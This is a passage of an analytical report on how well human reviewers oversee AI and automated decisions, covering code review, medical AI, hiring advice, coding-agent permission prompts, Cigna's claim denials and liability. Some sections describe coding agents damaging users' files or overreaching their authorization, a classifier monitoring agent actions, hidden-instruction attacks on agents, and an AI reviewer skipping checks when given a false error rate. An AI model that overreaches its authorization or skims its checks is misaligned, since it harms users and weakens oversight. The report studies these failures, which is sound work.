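A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, when they should have become more common if weaker review had let through a lot of code that failed at once. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change. But the developers opened more new features by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

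This is fairly good evidence that quality didn't collapse. Automated reviewers may be catching many of the errors that people used to catch, or silent approvals may never have caught many in the first place. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides some support for a favourable reading. It compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with as many human-written ones in popular Python projects, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely, or less likely, to introduce bugs. But its data end in November 2025, and developers had mostly given the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks.

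However, reverts reflect only problems that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and dealt with by undoing that change instead of repairing it. AI has made repairs easier to write, so developers may revert less often for that reason alone. At the company's April 2026 level of AI usage, bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests overall had risen to 1.8 times theirs. Part of that difference may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make fixes easier to identify. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

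The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the data ended. A security hole or a poor design can go unnoticed for longer than that.

Only planted errors or a similar test of the catch rate would show whether the lost human reviews had been a meaningful check.

### Less thorough review at a multinational

Reviewers at a much larger software company describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers there and an analysis of 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

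| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| I review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
| Someone merges a change I wanted to review without my review | 19% | 14% |

The last of these differences was not statistically significant. People at this company seem to have responded mainly by reviewing less thoroughly, with less sign that they skipped review altogether. One developer said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

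The survey also suggests that L is rising for some changes. Almost half of respondents (49%) said they more often encountered authors who couldn't explain or justify their own change, and only 26% said less often. A reviewer who can't get an explanation from the author has to work it out from the code, which takes longer. Descriptions that lack context have become less common, though, presumably because AI now writes the descriptions.

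Most respondents had used AI for reviewing and thought it improved both speed and quality. Yet those who used it had no less trouble keeping up, and in one comparison slightly more. This suggests that AI hadn't cleared the queue, but it could still have helped, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use it.

These are respondents' own comparisons with what they remember, and the response rate was 9%. The survey also went only to people who had recently written a review comment, which leaves out anyone who only approves changes without commenting. Those people might have reported even less thorough review, or might not have seen a problem.

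At the company that doubled its output, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was not clearly different from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern languages, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the code's age from that of its technology. Newman and colleagues' interviews help explain the result. Their interviewees said AI struggles where old and new practices exist side by side, because it can't easily tell which to follow. In very large codebases, it may also miss that another team has already solved the problem.

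An organization that runs mostly on old software may therefore gain little from AI coding tools. Its reviewers would also have fewer extra changes to read, although each one might take longer to check.

### How much agent-written code nobody reviews

Public software projects offer a wider view of human review than any one company. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects that used coding agents. Taken together, the projects merged more than half of all agent-written pull requests without any recorded human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. But the median project left almost none unreviewed in any month, so the result depends heavily on whether one pools all pull requests or looks at the typical project.

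Both figures can be true because a few busy projects dominate the total. Suppose nine projects each merge ten agent-written changes and review them all, while a tenth merges 110 and reviews none. Across all ten projects, 55% of the changes are unreviewed, but the median project has reviewed everything. The average of the projects' unreviewed rates is 10%.

Over the whole period, projects merged an average of 34.5% of agent-written changes and 30.5% of human ones without review. The average is far above the median because a substantial minority of projects reviewed nothing. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written changes merged all of them unreviewed, and by February 2026 only 13% did.

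The total is a better measure of how much unreviewed code is entering public software, while the median better describes what a typical project does. Neither shows whether the busiest projects became more careful or whether projects that are more careful now make up a larger share of the total.

The rate of independent review also depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer. She was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent-written changes. Counting her as an independent reviewer of the agent's work means that about 65% of agent-written changes were independently reviewed. But if the agent is considered her tool, she was reviewing her own work, and someone else took part in only about 25% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. Treating the agent as a tool seems more useful for oversight, since a developer who misunderstood the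 task when instructing the agent will probably still misunderstand it when she checks the result.

Automated review also makes it unclear whether a person checked the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for human-written ones in the same projects. But AI alone did 58% of those reviews. People helped review only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests, and about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent. The 30% is a minimum, because people may have read other pull requests without commenting.

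*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracks human review in prominent open-source AI projects up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few heavy users again account for much of the difference. For 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share fell below 30%, partly because the mix of active projects changed.

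The share of changes that were reviewed held up better than the depth of review. Outside those bulk accounts, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. It fell almost as much for changes with no sign of AI as for changes with signs of it, perhaps because many of the apparently human-written changes also contained AI-written code. The code may have become cleaner, or longer without having more problems. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so a shortage of reviewer time is at least as plausible an explanation.

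Agents' code received more human review over time in Agarwal and colleagues' projects, while human review declined at the company with the doubling target. The share of AI-written code may explain part of the contrast, since reviewers can treat AI-written changes like any others as long as there aren't too many. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests, whereas only 17% of those in Bodkin and colleagues' projects showed signs of AI use by the end of the study.

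### Patent examiners with less time

The software studies show that reviewers have less time for each change, but they provide little evidence of how that affects what reviewers let through. The best evidence on this comes from patent examination before generative AI. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses a US patent office rule that cuts examiners' time for each application by 10 to 15% with each promotion up the pay scale. Examiners at the top therefore have about half as long as those at the bottom.

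Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more patents afterwards. Because the hours drop at the moment of promotion, a change at that moment suggests that the lost time is the cause. Examiners might also grant more as they gain experience, for example because they trust their own judgment more, but that effect would build up gradually.

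The effect appears to be large. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports later figures from the same researchers, based on 1.4 million applications. Examiners at one of the highest grades had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a much lower grade. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Naito summarizes the evidence as showing less searching, more grants and patents of lower average validity. More grants alone would not show that decisions were worse, since some of the rejections might have been mistakes.

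Patent examiners also do a different job from people who check AI drafts. They work through each application themselves, which takes an average of 19 hours according to Frakes and Wasserman. A claims handler with ten minutes has far less time to spare, but she may also need less. The study is strong evidence that cutting review time can change decisions, though it can't show how much harm a cut from ten minutes to four would do.

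Patent offices may soon provide a more direct test. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month doesn't establish a trend, but examiners would need much more time if applications stayed at that level.

The examiners became more lenient, rather than just more erratic, because the office's legal default is to presume that an application is valid unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time therefore tends to grant the patent. A claims handler's default is whatever the assistant has drafted, so if she runs out of time, she will pay the claims it wrongly accepted and refuse the ones it wrongly rejected.

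## Why reviewers who are present miss errors

A claims handler can have the whole file, the authority to change a draft and ten free minutes, and still approve a draft that wrongly refuses a claim. Lack of time makes these errors more likely to be missed, as it did for the patent examiners, but it doesn't explain every miss. Reviewers also rely on the answer already in front of them, tire of approving things, stop looking for errors that rarely occur, and lose practice at the work they are checking. The cause matters because extra time would help a rushed handler but do little for one who no longer recognizes a valid claim.

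### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest experiments come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several studies. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They kept its first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

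| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were misled least often, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics, because no patient's health was at stake and real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. But the frequent errors also gave the radiologists more chances to notice that the suggestions were unreliable than they would have with a better system.

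An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. An AI assistant that highlights signs of fraud in insurance claims could likewise make reviewers more likely to miss fraud that it doesn't highlight.

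Wrong advice from people can mislead reviewers too. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. A senior colleague's note might mislead a handler just as easily, but a colleague writes notes on only a few claims, while a faulty assistant drafts the notes on all of them.

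Training doesn't reliably stop reviewers from missing errors either. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI were given cases with suggestions from a language model. One group saw seriously wrong suggestions in half of its cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that saw the model's unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

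AI can still improve medical decisions overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. The AI may have misled some readers in that trial too, but its help outweighed the harm. But a hospital that relies on readers as a safeguard needs to know how often they correct the AI, which the total detection rate doesn't show.

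### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, rejecting output that is correct. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little.

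The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both mistakes in a larger experiment on hiring and lending, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a small loan, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back.

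The researchers then trained "generic" AI models, which could use gender and nationality to predict who would do well, and "fair" models, which could not. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the two kinds of AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They also told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

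The professionals were as reluctant to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The advice still changed who got chosen. The professionals somewhat favoured women when working alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove their own nationality bias.

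Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. That fits the low rate at which people followed the AI. But the professionals still followed its advice just enough to pass on its bias, though too little to benefit from its accuracy. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

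Participants had only a few euros at stake, so a bank employee deciding on a real mortgage might check more carefully. The generic models were also somewhat more accurate on the researchers' own data, which gave participants a financial reason to follow them, similar to a real bank's. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

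People seem to follow biased advice more closely when they have little other information. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the participants' choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI. They may have relied on its recommendation because nothing in the files separated the equally qualified candidates. An insurance claims handler could do the same with a borderline claim.

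### Approving too many requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to look less closely at each request for approval when answering many similar ones. AI coding agents are a good place to study it, because many ask the user before they run a command or change a file. A developer may answer hundreds of these prompts in one session, nearly all for harmless actions.

The largest study appears in an August announcement from Anthropic about its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with auto mode, in which a classifier (another AI model) decides whether each action may go ahead. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission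 prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals also give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

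An organization that used both checks and blocked every command either one rejected would have caught 943 commands, only six more than with the classifier alone. The human reviewers caught few dangers that the classifier missed.

Scrutiny fell as sessions went on. Testers who saw the dangerous command early rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline among testers looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they rejected the command so rarely overall, since about 83% approved it even when it came early. Many of them probably never read the prompts closely, or didn't recognize the danger when they did.

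Claude Code's users behave similarly in their own work, approving 97% of single permission requests. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may be partly because plans give them more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format, while plans and file edits come with more context. A developer may also reject a plan that has no errors because she would rather do the job another way, so the gap between 39% and 3% shows that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they catch errors.

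Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules permit almost anything. About 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

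*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving rather than growing trust in the agent. Automatic approval also does not always mean that the user has stopped paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching the whole job instead, which might be a better check.

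Reports of damage point to both fatigue and poor information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever that file contains. These reports can't show how common damage is, because people don't file one when a prompt prevents harm, but they come from outside Anthropic and describe real losses.

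### How far the Anthropic result reaches

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose unsaved work is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them could have recognized the danger if they had read the prompt, so the study can't separate inattention from lack of knowledge. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

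The study also tested only one kind of error, which is easy for software to detect. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous no matter who asked for it. Other errors are actions that would have been fine if the user had asked for them. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a vague request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. The user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant, but nobody has measured how often she would catch them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against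 AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. In the earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain its lead.

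Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's supporting evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but users had chosen the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm. In another test, an outside firm tried 720 times to trick Anthropic's newest models in auto mode with instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and never succeeded. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than the classifier.

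Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these weaknesses to explain. Quick human approval is very probably a poor check on plainly dangerous commands, and software is a better one. The human figure shouldn't be applied to a claims handler who reads a file for ten minutes, though it is a better fit for one who clicks through a list of payouts late on a Friday. Anthropic itself wrote in the earlier post that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

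### Errors too rare to look for

As an AI system improves, a reviewer meets fewer errors, and she may catch a smaller share of those that remain. In visual search, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Checking less can also be sensible. Lijo (2026) works this out in *Counting the Bandages* for a reviewer who weighs the minutes she spends checking against the minutes she would lose later to a missed error.

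In his model, the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes, if there is one, is

1 − e^(−t/k)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking are the most productive, and each further minute adds less. Suppose an error costs *M* minutes if it gets through and *R* minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work on average. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, her best checking time is

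t = k × ln(q/q\*), where q\* = k/(M − R)

When *q* is below the threshold *q\**, checking isn't worth her time at all. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes for *k*, 10 for *R* and 600 for *M*, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. With those values, the formula gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
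| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

When the AI improves from 10% errors to 1%, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes on every draft, but customers receive just as many wrong decisions. A better AI reduces that number only once the error rate falls below the threshold. Whether the number stays exactly constant above the threshold depends on the assumed shape of the search, but reviewers tend to check less as errors become rarer regardless of that shape. A low catch rate therefore isn't always a sign of laziness or fatigue.

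The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, but she learns it mostly from the errors she notices. If 10% of drafts are wrong and she believes 5% are, she checks less, and twice as many errors get through. Missing them then supports her low estimate. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that serious failures may be too rare to correct this gap, so the first visible sign could be a case with grave consequences.

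Lijo also tested the effect of giving reviewers a false error rate, but his reviewers were AI models, not people. A Claude model checked 40 one-page briefs, each containing nine financial figures for three companies, and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The model corrected all 12 when its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When they gave a false rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

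The model missed wrong figures only because it didn't look up the lines that showed they were wrong. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, it called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

The model was partly following its instructions, which also gave the cost of a lookup and of a missed error. At those costs, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong. People rarely have such exact figures, so the experiment doesn't show that a claims handler would react as sharply to a supplier's claim of 97% accuracy. The result is more directly relevant to organizations that use one AI model to review another, since an overoptimistic accuracy figure in the reviewer's instructions could prevent most of the checking.

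### Losing the skill to notice

A reviewer needs to be able to do at least part of the work herself to see that a machine has done it badly, and that ability may fade if she seldom does the work any more. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

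In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, Sánchez reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

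The study was also not randomized, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed likelier to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez calls the result an early signal and notes that it can't show whether the doctors lost skill or just behaved differently, or whether any loss of skill lasts.

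A Norwegian trial designed to look for lasting effects found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

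| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those before it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so they may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. If that explanation is correct, vigilance faded and came back with practice. This is more reassuring for medical training than for oversight, because reviewers normally keep using the AI, as the Polish doctors did.

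The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors were on average about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The finding for experienced doctors is firmer, but it comes from six people, of whom three got better and three got worse. The trial also left out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to overlook.

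Starting training with AI might even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better examinations than those trained conventionally. Their study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial.

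In all these studies, doctors kept performing the examination themselves, with or without AI. A claims handler whose job changes from writing decisions to approving drafts loses much more practice than those doctors did. The colonoscopy results can't show how quickly she would lose the ability to spot a bad draft, and a new colleague who has only ever approved drafts may never acquire it.

### Doctors at Cigna who did not open the file

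All these problems arise when the reviewer does look at the case. But doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals without looking at the cases, according to an investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares procedures with diagnoses and is not a recent AI model. Still, any automated system could be used in the same way, with the software selecting claims and a doctor formally deciding them.

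*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. A blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna sent a letter, signed by one of its medical directors, refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". Internal records showed that the director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

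Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told the reporters they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy and to use medical judgment. Former employees said that doctors saw no patient records under PxDx, and one former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even a five-minute look at each file would have taken 25,000 hours.

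Cigna told the reporters that their coverage was biased and incomplete, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The figures don't show how many of the refusals were wrong, and a simple rule about which tests suit which diagnoses might be right most of the time. Van Terheyden had already had his test, so the refusal affected his bill and not his treatment. But a doctor who sees no patient records and spends about a second on a claim can't catch the rule's mistakes. If the reporters' account is accurate, this was an unusually clear case of nominal review.

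A later investigation, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), describes a doctor who did look at the files. Debby Day, who had worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed cases prepared by nurses and found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain refusal.

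Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Day, a former employee, said her managers didn't want to hear about the mistakes she caught, put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she told the reporters. By her account, catching errors made her too slow, which illustrates why a reviewer needs protection as well as skill. This is only one person's account, and people, not software, had prepared her files.

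Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna's doctors used the PxDx algorithm to refuse thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna argued that it had not used PxDx to refuse treatment for three of the plaintiffs, and the judge agreed that those three lacked standing to claim it had (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

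In that ruling, at the end of March 2025, the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

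One more plaintiff dropped out of the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court for slightly more time. Under their proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent other policyholders as a class, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

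## Liability and legal requirements for human review

Policyholders are suing Cigna over claim denials that its software selected and its doctors signed. Organizations worry about such lawsuits before they deploy AI as well as after. Anyone who might have to pay for a wrong output has a reason to hold the system back. Many laws also require a person to take part in the decision.

Liability and oversight rules affect the reviewer differently. A court that awards damages starts from the harm someone suffered, whereas most oversight rules specify who must take part in a decision and what qualifications that person needs, regardless of how many errors the person catches.

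### Stopping, asking for approval or keeping a person

Rob Hornby of AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who might be liable further down the chain is "just stopping the activity". Banks, for instance, worry about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. One company may have built the model, another the shopping agent, and a third sold the goods. The bank chose none of them, but it holds the account, so the customer will probably call the bank first. The bank can avoid the problem by blocking purchases by AI agents, but that prevents the deployment. Hornby's account is evidence that this happens, but he gives no figures on how often.

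A bank that wants to continue can ask its lawyers for approval. They will want to know which company pays under each contract and what the bank could prove if a customer complained. A lawyer gets little credit for approving a system that works but shares the blame if it fails, so she has good reason to ask for one more test. Executives, by contrast, are under pressure to adopt AI. The recruiter Jeff Christian told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership teams because they "can't make the jump into AI".

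Keeping a person in the process can satisfy both the lawyer and the executive. The bank might ask the customer to confirm each purchase, which is sensible because she knows what she wanted. But after approving 40 ordinary purchases, she may approve the next one without reading it, much as testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The bank can then cite her approval, so the confirmation step may protect the bank more than the customer.

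Liability gives an organization a financial reason to review carefully only if enough wronged people bring claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer's AI assistant drafts 100 refusals, five of them wrong, and that a ten-minute review of each would catch three of the five. Reviewing all 100 costs $800, and each wrongful refusal that reaches a tribunal costs $800. If every wronged customer went to a tribunal, the reviews would save $2,400 in tribunal costs. If only one in ten did, the reviews would save an average of $240, less than they cost. A ten-second signature might still be worth paying for if it helped the insurer argue that it had taken care. Small losses and infrequent claims are common in insurance and customer service.

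### Air Canada's chatbot

One small loss did reach a tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the opposite. Moffatt applied within a week of booking, and the airline refused.

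In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

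The decision is well known but narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could show careful testing might win a similar case, whereas Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers also did not suggest that a person should have checked the chatbot's answers.

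A person noticed the error before the case was decided. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt did not get a refund for another year.

Human decisions contain plain errors too, including this one. Rivers made two ten-dollar mistakes in adding up the fares and taxes he lists, so the damages should have been $670.88.

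### A benefits office with one reviewer

Suppose a public benefits office uses AI to assess applications for housing support, and the software drafts 240 refusals a day. A rule requires human review, so the office hires one reviewer to confirm or change each draft. She has six hours a day, or 90 seconds per draft. A proper review takes 12 minutes because she has to read the applicant's payslips and tenancy agreement, so she could properly review only 30 drafts a day. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, 12 people a day will be wrongly refused unless she catches the errors.

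Whether the office has complied depends on which rule applies to it. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, the ranking of job applicants and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The home insurer's assistant for spoiled-food claims is probably in neither group, because Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

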